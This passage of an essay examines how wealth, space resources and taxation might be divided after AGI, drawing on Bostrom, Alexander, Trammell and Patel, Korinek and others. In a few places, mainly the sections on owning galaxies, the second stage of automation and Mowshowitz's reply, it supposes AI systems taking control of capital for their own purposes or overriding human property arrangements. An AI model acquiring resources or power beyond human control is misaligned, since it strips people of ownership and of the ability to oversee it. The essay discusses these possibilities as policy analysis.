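A long and comfortable life is harder to classify, because comfort is satiable but length may not be. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that lifespans in the far future would depend on usable energy, and that a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much of this energy as one galaxy. The owner of one galaxy would then die roughly a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand, though the post grants that the owner of one would still live extremely long. A sufficientarian can reply that at some point a life has been long enough, but anyone who thinks another good year is always worth having cannot treat long life as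 satiable.

### Three criteria for sharing the gains

Bostrom and colleagues ask what people should want from a transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outstrips human abilities. They try to stay neutral between ideologies, so they ask how a person's existing view should shift in such circumstances rather than how much equality is right. Three of their criteria concern allocation.

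Under "universal benefit", everyone who is alive at the transition, or whom it could harm, should "get some share of the benefit". A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the danger of a catastrophe, so fairness requires that she also share in the gains. A small payment would count as "some share", but the argument for the criterion is for a "commensurate" portion, and if everyone runs much the same risk of dying, everyone seems to be owed much the same compensation. That compensation depends on the size of the risk and need not grow with the fortunes of those who imposed it. The criterion therefore supports an equal payment of some size but does not limit what anyone keeps beyond that.

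The second criterion, "epsilon-magnanimity", is named after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. Under this criterion, society should realize a wide range of satiable values once a "minute fraction of total resources" would suffice, provided that cost is almost the only objection to them. Examples include a basic income for all and help for animals. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output would give everyone in the world an excellent life. Whether the state gives 0.1%, 1% or 10% may not matter much, but it is crucial that it gives more than 0%. They conclude that the priority should be to make zero generosity unlikely, though they add that more than the minimum would be nice. Equality would not meet this criterion, because it would take more than a minute fraction of resources and people oppose it for reasons other than cost.

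Besides defending existing claims, "continuity" calls for enough order and institutional stability that people can strike insurance-like bargains before anyone knows who will win. It also holds that neither concentration (income or influence becoming more unequal) nor permutation (people's future rank losing its connection with their present one) should be "unnecessarily large". Continuity thus gives a reason to stop one company from acquiring everything, which a floor alone does not. But its baseline is the present distribution, so a world that preserved today's ranks and ratios forever would do very well by it.

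Together, the criteria support a high floor and a presumption against growing concentration, but no ceiling. They do not support the negative thesis, because an egalitarian could accept all three and still want more equality.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies develop AGI under arrangements that encourage wide international shareholding and reduce the risk of expropriation. This could spread ownership more widely. It would also make existing holdings more secure, and people who can't afford shares would still depend on a guaranteed minimum.

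### A permanent hierarchy with plenty for everyone

In his essay on capital, AGI and human ambition, Rudolf Laine accepts that everyone may live in comfort but still objects to the result. In his best case the world resembles "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where AI supports everyone as oil does in Norway now. Today a person without money can still rise by founding a company or making a discovery. Once AI does both better than any human, and everyone's capital grows at the same rate, whoever was rich when AGI arrived stays rich. People's importance would then depend on what they or a relative did before AGI, such as working at OpenAI. Laine also fears that states would care less about citizens whose work they no longer needed.

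Scott Alexander's reply on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, gives eight reasons for doubt. Several are predictions that the hierarchy will not form or will not last. AI might kill everyone or make property meaningless, and rich people might divide their fortunes among thousands of children. Alexander thinks it "pretty likely" that governments will step in, since voters who tolerate great fortunes while capitalism drives growth may not tolerate immortal, unemployed plutocrats. High enough taxes would eventually make everyone equal. If he is right, a lasting hierarchy is less of a worry, but only because voters will have demanded more than a guaranteed minimum.

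He also suggests that most people would barely notice the hierarchy. The world has about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy has about 400 billion stars, so the rich might settle on a world of their own and never meet anyone poorer. Or each plutocrat might rule a colony as an "immortal god-king" and compete for residents by offering better living conditions. Such distance would prevent envy and shame, as it does in Parfit's Divided World, but it would not prevent domination in the second scenario, where one person rules the planet others live on. The residents could leave only if their ruler let them go and another colony took them in.

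Around New Year 2026, Alexander returned to the subject in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a reply to well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared joining a "permanent underclass" unless they got rich quickly. Even under an oligarchy, he wrote, the worst they could expect was a terraformed moon in a galaxy belonging to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Soon afterwards, in *Open Thread 415*, he calculated that if the economy grows a hundredfold, 1% of it will equal the whole of today's economy, and if it grows a millionfold, 0.0001% will. Americans now redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

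A generous floor looks affordable on these figures, but it would not be secure, because recipients could not enforce a billionaire's pledge and a donor can attach conditions. Alexander also concedes that AI executives might stage coups, that a tiny group might take power, and that people who lose their jobs early may have a very bad time before growth arrives. He calls these serious concerns about democracy, freedom and inequality, and distinguishes them from the fear of being poor. His view here is close to that of Laine, who was not mainly worried about poverty either.

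### What plenty leaves unanswered

People value mobility for several reasons, and abundance satisfies only one of them, the desire to escape hardship.

Permanent inequality is a separate problem. Suppose two people have incomes of 100 and 1,000 and trade places every century. Over a very long life they do equally well. If they never trade places, one always has ten times the other's income, and over a very long life the total difference becomes enormous. Alexander himself points out that a permanent gap could open between generations. If investments grew a thousandfold in the first year, a person who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later. People born after returns had fallen might never catch up.

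Mobility is an incomplete remedy because it changes who is at the top without narrowing the gap. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons typically want less inequality and would not be satisfied if a few of the poor swapped places with the rich.

No distribution of wealth would fully remove Laine's regret about ambition. If AI surpasses everyone at science, business and philosophy, a person with an equal share of the world's wealth still can't make a discovery that AI would not have made sooner. Alexander offers renown as consolation, since historians of a galactic civilization may study everyone who lived through the transition. But this would console only people alive now, and it would add another rank that no one born later could reach.

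A few owners would also decide what most resources are for. Suppose 1% of everything pays for a generous floor and the owners direct the other 99%. They would choose whether distant worlds hold cities, monuments or nothing, and which new beings exist there. Alexander imagines the plutocrats settling the galaxy with their own descendants, or with people they have designed, and leaving everyone else on Earth. He expects the plutocrats to treat these people well, and inequality among them to be low. He may be right, but this outcome depends entirely on the owners' goodwill. Bostrom and colleagues warn that it may become cheap to create vast numbers of digital minds and easy to mistreat them where nobody can see. A payment to people on Earth would not help such minds. Universal rights would help more, but the owners would still make every choice that the rights left open.

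Nobody has yet earned, bought or reached distant stars, so somebody has to make the first rule for assigning them. How rich a person was in the decade when AGI arrived is a strange basis for that rule. A defender of the floor can object that people should have no more say over stars they will never visit than strangers have over how a person spends her salary, but the comparison is weak because a salary has already been earned.

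### Dividing space

Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> reachable stars, assuming that self-copying probes work and no other civilization is in the way. Equal division among eight billion people would give each person 125 million to 12.5 billion stars.

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a scenario but does not predict it. Alexander, who helped write it, describes the scenario in *Introducing Plan A*. In the scenario, a citizen's dividend begins in 2033 at $25,000 per person per year and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. The AI Futures Project moved the galaxy auctions to an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that the subject would put off policymakers in Washington. According to the LessWrong post on permanent inequality, the plan distributes claims to space broadly but lets people sell them, so the rich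 end up in control by trading assets on Earth for those claims.

The post compares this with Russia's voucher privatization, in which citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade. It proposes making the shares inalienable, as the law already does with most pension rights. The obvious drawback is that people could not trade shares they have no use for. The supplement to *AI 2040* floats a waiting period before any sale, which would be less restrictive but also less protective.

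Dividing space in stages would leave some for later generations. The supplement considers releasing 10% of resources at once, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. The post suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light-years now and each further shell of the same thickness later. The tenth shell would have 271 times the volume of the first allocation, so early winners would hold very little of the total. One commenter objected that people could clone themselves to collect more shares, and the post's author replied that clones could count as one claimant. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar rule for votes, in which anyone who creates a new voter splits their own voting power with it.

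*How to Make the Future Better*, from the research organization Forethought, likewise favours delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, Forethought philosopher William MacAskill cites the US-led satellite network Intelsat as a precedent. Intelsat started under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements began five years later and took another four. Delay helps only if nobody seizes the resources in the meantime, and MacAskill worries that a country or company could gain power by acquiring resources within the solar system.

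Any division also needs enforcement over enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) gives the example of two people, one on Earth and one in the Andromeda galaxy, who agree to use some of their resources for each other's ends. Neither can easily check that the other is doing so. Forethought discusses superintelligent surveillance as a way to prevent anarchy. Whoever controlled that surveillance might have more power than any owner of galaxies, so equal shares would not guarantee equal power.

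*on owning galaxies*, a 2026 essay, rejects the whole discussion as unimaginative. It argues that property rights depend on force, that a superintelligence would have more force than any state, and that even a well-aligned one would have no reason to preserve an arbitrary distribution of wealth. Alexander replied in the comments that developers might succeed in making AI follow their instructions, as they try to do today, and that existing government and money could then carry over because nobody would have time to replace them. He gave no reason why present fortunes should be preserved.

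### Whether to stop at the floor

The best argument for guaranteeing only a floor is that it is more likely to last than equal division. Suppose a floor that takes 1% of all resources has a 95% chance of lasting because the owners barely notice it, while equal division has a 70% chance because they fight it. Suppose also that if either settlement collapses, everyone but the owners gets nothing. If the floor would satisfy all of a person's wants, that person should choose it, since a larger share would add nothing to their life. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever equal division is even slightly more fragile. A contest over the other 99% could also be dangerous in itself if it led rival states to hurry or to fight.

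The argument fails for people with scope-sensitive wants. The floor gives each of them 1% of an equal share, so at these odds equal division gives them about 74 times as much in expectation.

Abundance also weakens the usual objections to equality. A large basic income today would take a big part of output and might lead many people to stop working, but after full automation production would not depend on their work. If wants are satiable, the owners need their surplus no more than anyone else does. Anyone who argues that a hundred million stars would add nothing to poor people's lives should also accept that the rich could give up those stars without ruining their own. If wants are scope-sensitive, the owners do lose something by sharing, but refusing to share deprives everyone else of the same kind of benefit.

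The best reply is that a few owners may have vast projects while almost everyone else wants only a good life, in which case equal division would frustrate the few and benefit nobody. That is possible, but the owners should not decide what everyone else wants. Equal shares that people could later sell or give away would let them show what they want, although Russia's experience suggests waiting before allowing sales.

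The case for equal shares is strongest for resources that nobody owns yet, such as those in space, because dividing them takes nothing away from anyone. Those who pay for the probes to reach them could recover their costs first. Existing companies already have shareholders, whose claims a follower of Nozick would defend and many others would at least want to compensate. A person could therefore support equal shares of resources in space but only a guaranteed minimum from the wealth that exists when AGI arrives.

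## Economic models of inequality under full automation

Economists can partly answer whether full automation would lead to a settlement like B, in which everyone has enough and one person has vastly more, if governments did little to prevent it. They can also estimate the cost of guaranteeing everyone enough and the cost of narrowing the gap between richest and poorest, which are very different.

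### Why accumulating capital has raised wages

Making almost anything takes both labour and capital, which here means everything productive other than labour, from a barber's scissors to a factory. As long as neither is much use without the other, saving by the rich tends to help workers. If the rich save so much that the stock of machines grows faster than the workforce, each new machine adds less than the last, because fewer workers are free to use it, and the return on machines falls. Each worker has more equipment, so an hour of work becomes more valuable and employers bid up wages. If the return falls faster than the number of machines rises, the owners' combined income shrinks even though they own more.

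*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compares this to a desert in which a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs one more oasis earns more. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that together they earn less than before, and everyone else gets cheap water.

Whether this correction works depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 2% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Accumulating capital lowers the capital share, the part of total income that goes to owners of assets, if the elasticity is below 1 and raises it if the elasticity is above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not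 easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in a 2013 book that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless taxes or shocks such as wars interrupt it. His argument requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1. If the elasticity had been that high, it would be a coincidence that capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel side with Piketty's critics about the past, but they think AI will make his assumption true.

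### When machines can replace workers

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes the change with three production functions. Before industrialization, output was *A* · *F*(*T*, *L*), where *A* is technology, *T* is land and *L* is labour. Land was scarce, and people multiplied until wages fell to subsistence. In the industrial age, output became *A* · *F*(*K*, *L*). People could build capital, *K*, much faster than the workforce grew, so labour was the bottleneck and its average return rose about twentyfold. With AGI and capable robots, output becomes *A* · *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*), where *M* is machines that can do whatever workers do. Firms can add to *M* without limit, so labour is no longer scarce, and nobody will pay a worker more than a machine costs for the same job.

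The next table shows how much depends on the elasticity. Each economy has the same workers and starts with an output of 100, divided equally between wages and capital income. Technology stays the same, and only the amount of capital changes.

| Capital per worker | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wages 50, capital 50 | wages 50, capital 50 | wages 50, capital 50 |
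| 4 | wages 128, capital 32 | wages 75, capital 150 | wages 50, capital 200 |
| 100 | wages 196, capital 2 | wages 275, capital 2,750 | wages 50, capital 5,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, owners who accumulate a hundred times as much capital earn almost no income from it. If the two are perfect substitutes, wages stay the same and the owners receive all the growth. The middle case makes it hard to treat inequality and poverty as one problem, because wages rise more than fivefold, further than in either of the other cases, while their share of total income falls from half to 9%.

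Trammell and Patel expect the capital share to approach 100%. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that this outcome requires very specific conditions. It could happen if capital and labour were perfect substitutes, so that humans had no comparative advantage in any task. Otherwise, capital would have to keep growing faster than labour forever. But people add capital only while the return on the next machine compensates them for waiting and for the machine's loss of value. Albrecht puts the return they require for waiting at about 3% a year. Fast progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly, and he thinks the hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value annually. The annual return would then have to stay above 33%, however much capital already existed. If it fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with a capital share of 70% or 80%.

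This is a good reason not to treat 100% as a forecast. But the 30% figure depends on continued progress, because hardware becomes obsolete quickly only while better hardware keeps arriving. If progress slowed, machines would hold their value for longer and the required return would fall.

### Labour's share of income so far

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the share is on track to be below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929. A narrower measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses, was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since that series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

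Most of the decline happened before AI could have caused it. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that the nonfarm series stood at 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the latest lows largely predate the AI boom. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers, though he saw signs that it was replacing younger and less experienced ones in some sectors (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

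Labour's share has recently fallen faster than it has over the long run. In the bureau's data series, *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), it was 1.6% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier. If it kept falling at that rate, it would halve in about 43 years. Even that would be far from full automation, and one year is a weak basis for a trend.

Wages can grow even as workers' share of income falls, if other income grows faster. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, points out that this other income includes taxes on production and the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, so not all of it goes to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose by 68% and after-tax corporate profits by 113%, but dividends and interest payments rose by 52%. Companies kept most of the extra profit, and their undistributed earnings rose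 by 168%.

Long is right that the labour share is a poor measure of living standards, but her point about undistributed earnings is less reassuring about wealth inequality. Profits that a company reinvests still belong to its shareholders and make their shares more valuable. Trammell and Patel expect much more wealth to grow this way, reinvested rather than spent.

### From a high capital share to extreme inequality

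A high capital share produces extreme inequality only if few people own the capital. Economists usually measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between two randomly chosen people divided by twice the mean. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person in a large population has everything.

The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, according to Trammell and Patel. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, but revised it after the report they had relied on went offline.) An income Gini of 0.42 means that the incomes of two randomly chosen Americans differ, on average, by 84% of the mean income. If everyone's wealth were in the same index fund and wages vanished, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75, matching the wealth Gini. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

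But people don't all own the same assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and roughly half the wealth of the poorest half of the population is real estate, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Company shares do benefit from automation, but their ownership is far more concentrated. The wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6% and the bottom half own 1%. If holdings were equal within each group, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90, but holdings within the top 1% are very unequal, so the true figure is higher. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

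Albrecht's less extreme outcome would also produce record income inequality. Suppose capital income has a Gini of 0.9, wages have a Gini of 0.4, and the same people rank highest in both. If capital's share of income is 70%, the Gini for total income would be 0.75.

Unequal saving and unequal returns would then widen the gaps further. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, and one family reinvests 60% of its income while another reinvests 50%. Their fortunes grow at 12% and 10% a year. If they start equal, the first is about 2.5 times as large as the second after 50 years and about 37 times as large after 200. At a 5% return, the ratio after 50 years would be only 1.3. Rapid growth therefore makes small differences in saving matter more, and falling returns and rising wages would no longer narrow the resulting gaps.

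The family with the slower-growing fortune is not poor. Its wealth still grows 117-fold in those 50 years, while the other family's grows 289-fold. A sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis can see nothing wrong with this gap. The people in trouble are those with no wealth, because they have nothing to earn a return on.

Returns may also differ because large investors can buy assets that small ones cannot. Piketty found that the biggest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Young companies often grow fastest while they are private, when most savers cannot invest in them. The share of US corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel concede that AI might reverse this by making it cheaper to pool small savings or to judge what a private firm is worth, but they doubt that the gap in returns would close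 completely.

The same reasoning applies between countries. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. Once machines don't need workers, that advantage disappears, and a country's income depends mainly on how much capital it starts with. Natural resources would not make up for this soon, since they earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries. If each country had to pay for its own floor, what countries could afford might therefore range from a lavish floor to none at all.

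### What a floor would cost

A fixed payment takes a smaller share of a larger economy. With average income at $90,000 a person, roughly the American level, paying everyone $30,000 a year takes a third of all income. At ten times that average, it takes 3.3%. But if the government raised the payment in line with average income, to $300,000, it would still take a third, so the cost depends on whether "enough" is a fixed amount or rises with what other people have.

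Even a cheap income floor needs a tax that raises enough revenue when wages are a small part of income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that labour taxes would not. Labour taxes can raise at most (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)) of output, where α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the capital share is 40%, 10% when it is 90%, and 1% when it is 99%. All American taxes together now raise about 25% of output.

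Korinek and Lockwood would replace labour taxes with a tax on consumption. Its main advantage is that it does not discourage saving. Suppose a 100% tax doubles the price of everything. A person with $100 can buy $50 worth of goods today, or invest the money at 10% and buy $55 worth next year. Waiting still earns 10%, as it would without the tax. A 50% tax on investment income would cut that return to 5%. Without wages, a constant consumption tax amounts to a one-time levy on the wealth people had when it began, because all later spending comes out of that wealth and its returns. A 100% tax takes half of that wealth. If the revenue is shared equally, these payments become nearly all that anyone can spend as the tax rate rises, and consumption approaches complete equality.

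In practice, evasion and untaxed work at home would keep the tax rate well below that level. A floor costing 3.3% of income would also require a rate far below it.

A tax on land and other natural resources might even be enough to pay for the floor. Trammell and Patel reject it as a way to contain inequality because it can never raise more than the resources earn, which is about 5% of income. But if income rose tenfold, the floor would take only 3.3% of income. If resources kept their 5% share, a tax of two-thirds of their earnings would cover that. The tax would not slow growth, and owners could not avoid it by moving their land to another country.

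### Why a limit needs a different tax

Neither of these taxes would keep ownership from concentrating. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax paid out in equal sums distorts nothing in an economy where output is proportional to capital. But the tax collects nothing from a fortune until somebody spends it, so a family that reinvests 60% of its income still pulls away from one that reinvests 50%. If large investors also earn higher returns, the equal payments slow the concentration of ownership, but the same few people eventually own all the capital.

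Consumption can therefore be equal even when ownership is completely unequal. The economist Tom Holden objected to the essay, arguing that only inequality of consumption matters. If so, a consumption tax is enough. Anyone who worries about what owners can do with capital they never spend needs a tax that takes a larger share of larger fortunes.

In the example of the two families, the government would have to take about 1.8% of the faster-growing fortune each year to stop the gap from widening. Even a tax this small could make the economy much smaller in the long run. Today, a fall in saving does not permanently lower the growth rate, because long-run growth comes mainly from labour-saving technology, but it would if growth came from accumulating capital. If a tax reduced the growth of an economy's entire capital stock from 12% to 10% a year, and recipients spent the proceeds, the stock would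 be 59% smaller after 50 years. It would still be 117 times its original size, so the loss matters much more to someone who wants as much output as possible than to someone who wants everyone to have enough.

Capital can also move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment then goes to the other. At a return of 5%, it takes nearly a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much capital as the high-tax one. At a return of 100%, it takes less than a year. Robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers, and some might operate in international waters or in space. Rich countries can put pressure on tax havens now because havens have small economies, but a haven that attracted most of the world's new machines might soon have a larger economy than the countries pressuring it.

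For this reason Trammell and Patel think a steep tax on capital would need worldwide agreement, and they are not optimistic about getting one. They also suggest milder measures that governments could take, such as helping small savers pool their money, pushing fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public, or taxing large inheritances and subsidizing small ones. Inheritance taxes are likely to discourage saving less than other capital taxes, because about half of what people leave behind is money they meant to spend but died before spending. None of these measures would be needed to pay for the floor.

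### When the owners stop consuming

The consumption tax has another weakness, which also affects the floor. A person who owns a large part of the AI industry might already have everything they want and reinvest nearly all their income. If output is $900,000 a person and people consume only 10% of it, a floor of $30,000 is still 3.3% of output, but it is a third of all consumption.

In the second stage of automation that Korinek and Lockwood describe, AI systems may control capital and use it for purposes of their own. Their model has a single AI entity that owns all the capital and one representative human who lives on taxes. They compare taxing the capital to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now slows its growth and leaves less for later. In their simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which humans discount the future, so the government would take about 4% of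 the capital each year. If people care more about keeping consumption steady over time, and capital earns a net 20% a year, the best rate rises to about 11%.

This reverses their advice for the first stage, which is to tax the normal return on capital only if a consumption tax cannot raise enough. The choice of AI taxes also depends on the stage. A tax on robots that clean people's homes is a tax on consumption, so it suits the first stage. A tax on factory robots or computing hardware discourages investment, so they would mostly save it for the second. In both stages they favour heavy taxes on monopoly profits and other income beyond what was needed to attract the investment, although such income is hard to distinguish from the reward for taking a risk.

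The harvesting model has only one human, so it gives the total amount people should take from the machines, but not how much inequality to allow in dividing it among them.

### Objections to taxing capital

Albrecht thinks a capital tax would hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If the government taxes returns at 50%, investments have to yield 8% before tax, and savers stop paying for machines that yield less. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. The more easily capital replaces labour, the more the tax shrinks the stock of capital. A worldwide treaty would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still escape the tax by consuming their wealth instead of investing it.

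The argument is strongest during the transition, while most people still live on wages. After full automation there would be hardly any wages to depress. The harm would then be slower growth, which might shrink later payments to everyone. Albrecht also says that he equates inequality with the split between labour and capital to keep things simple. Such a model cannot show whether a tax would narrow the gaps among owners, which is the purpose of a range limit. His objection is a reason against introducing a steep capital tax early, but land and consumption taxes could still pay for a floor in the meantime. Waiting to tax capital steeply is also risky if the largest owners become harder to tax as their fortunes grow.

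In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he finds the premises implausible. Trammell and Patel assume that humans will keep control of advanced AI and continue to own most capital, and that the law will continue to uphold property claims of any size. Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems could own property and invested it better than people did, they would end up with nearly all of it. Taxes on human consumption would speed this up, since AI systems would not pay them. Korinek and Lockwood's harvesting tax is designed for that situation, but it requires a government that can still collect taxes from AI systems.

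If the premises hold, Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort, and he sees nothing wrong with other people owning galaxies. He would happily accept a world where he had a thousand times his current wealth and nobody he loved grew old. But he takes seriously the objection that wealth turns into power.

Trammell and Patel likewise see the risk of concentrated power as a reason to spread ownership. If only income mattered, they write, the state might as well own all the capital, gain the advantages of investing on a large scale, and divide the proceeds equally. Such an economy would not need a central plan, because AI managers could compete with one another inside it. But whoever ran the state would control all the capital. People who fear concentrated power therefore have a reason to prefer many private owners, and to accept some loss of growth to keep any of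 them from buying out the rest.

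## Studies of relative position and positional goods

After full automation, an income floor that cost 3% of all income could buy more food, clothing and medical care than most people want, and machines would keep making these things cheaper. But machines could not make more of a particular beach, and the people who owned the machines might want to live there too. The rich can make the poor worse off by bidding up the price of such places, even if they take nothing from them. The income a person needs therefore depends partly on what others have.

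### Two meanings of "positional"

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth* but never defined it exactly. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs them as scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least for some time. Hirsch's examples include paintings by old masters, land for leisure, top jobs and undiscovered tourist destinations. Nature limits the supply of some of these. Others lose their appeal as more people get them, as a secret beach does once crowds arrive. Who gets such a good usually depends on how people rank in something else, such as income or, for jobs, qualifications.

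Hirsch expected these goods to matter more as societies grew richer. People whose basic needs are met start to want things that only a minority can have, and they work and study longer to get ahead of one another. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of the book, he argued that no amount of growth can satisfy desires for social distinction, exclusive access and leadership. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that the supply of some goods is inherently limited but finds Hirsch's conclusions needlessly gloomy.

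Philosophers mostly use a different definition, from a 2006 article by Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, "Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods". They call a good positional if its value to the people who have it depends on how much of it they have compared with others. Education is their main example. A bachelor's degree helps a lot in finding a job when few others have one, but much less when most rivals have doctorates, even though the graduate knows as much as before. When people at the top get more of a positional good, others therefore become worse off even if they keep what they had.

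Swimming at the beach, by contrast, is just as pleasant whatever the neighbours own. Their wealth matters only because it affects who can afford to live nearby. Tyssedal suggests calling goods like the beach "fixed-supply goods", which leaves the word "positional" for goods like the degree.

### An auction for lakeside homes

Suppose a lake has ten homes on its shore and thirty households want one. Twenty of the households live on a guaranteed minimum income of 100 a year, and the other ten each receive 1,000 a year from machines they own. Every household will bid up to 30% of its income. The machine owners can bid up to 300 and the others only 30, so the machine owners get all ten homes and pay slightly more than 30 for each.

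AGI then doubles the floor to 200 and multiplies the owners' incomes by ten, to 10,000. A household on the floor can now bid 60, and an owner can bid 3,000. The twenty households have twice as much money but still can't live by the lake, and all that changes is that the owners now pay slightly more than 60. The size of the gap doesn't matter here, since the owners would also outbid them with incomes of 201.

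The gap does matter when rich households can buy a second home or a larger garden. Suppose there are 100 hectares of building land by the lake, and 90 households live on the income floor while 10 are owners. At first, every household spends 20% of its income on this land.

| | Floor | Owner's income | Price per hectare | Hectares per household on the floor | Hectares per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
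| Before AGI | 100 | 1,000 | 38 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| Floor doubles, owners' incomes rise tenfold | 200 | 10,000 | 236 | 0.17 | 8.5 |
| Both rise tenfold | 1,000 | 10,000 | 380 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| Floor doubles, owners' incomes rise tenfold, owners spend 1% on land | 200 | 10,000 | 46 | 0.87 | 2.2 |

In the second row, households on the income floor lose two-thirds of their land although their incomes have doubled. If everyone spends the same fraction of income on a fixed-supply good, each household's share of the good equals its share of total income. The poorest person's 120 is 0.24% of all income in settlement B and 3.1% in settlement D, so it buys thirteen times as much lakeside land in D. If the figures are in money, the poorest person has a self-interested reason to prefer D after all.

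The last row shows how much the result depends on what the rich want. If the owners lose interest in the lake as they get richer, the households on the floor end up with more land than before. The same would happen if the very rich moved to other planets, but not if they bought up coastline.

### When taking from the top helps the rest

Brighouse and Swift concluded from their definition that prioritarians, and sometimes sufficientarians, would have reason to level down, just as egalitarians do. If people's education is worth less to them because others have more, then reducing the education of those at the top benefits everyone else, even if nobody receives what the top has lost. Summarizing an earlier version of the article in *More on Positional Goods*, Harry Brighouse (2004) granted that an unequal distribution may leave people worse off with respect to one good and still better off overall.

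Tyssedal rejects the conclusion with an example. Ten people compete for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If the differences in education narrow but everyone keeps the same rank, the same three people get the jobs. If everyone has the same education, employers have to choose in some other way, which may or may not favour the people who lost before.

Christopher Freiman's *Priority and Position* responds to a related claim by Brighouse and Swift, that growth cannot help people who have less of a positional good because more for some must mean less for others. According to Cass's *Positional Goods and Social Equality* (2023), Freiman argues that growth can increase the supply of what the good is used to obtain. For example, if unequal education leads to new industries, there may be more good jobs for everyone.

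Tyssedal's example refutes the general claim, but it works only because rank alone decides who gets a job. In court, a person may well beat an opponent with a slightly better lawyer but probably not one with a hundred excellent lawyers, so reducing the stronger side's advantage helps the weaker side. The same is true when the rich and the poor bid for the same land and the rich can buy any amount of it. The fire that destroyed most of the fifth person's fortune in B would then help the poorest person by multiplying their share of income, and so the amount of lakeside land they could buy, by sixteen.

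### Choosing between rank and income

People may also mind having less than others even when it does them no other harm. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested this in a survey of 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. As Harvard Magazine describes it, each of the 12 questions offered two imaginary worlds, one where respondents have twice as much of something as everyone else, and another where they have double that amount but less than everyone else. For income, 48% chose the first world, accepting half as much income in order to have more than others.

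In Solnick and Hemenway's survey, more respondents chose rank over income when the sums were larger. About a third preferred earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 to earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. When all the sums were four times as large, 48% chose the smaller income. One explanation is that money becomes less useful as people get more of it, so richer people give up less by choosing higher rank. If so, concern about rank might be stronger in a world where everyone is rich.

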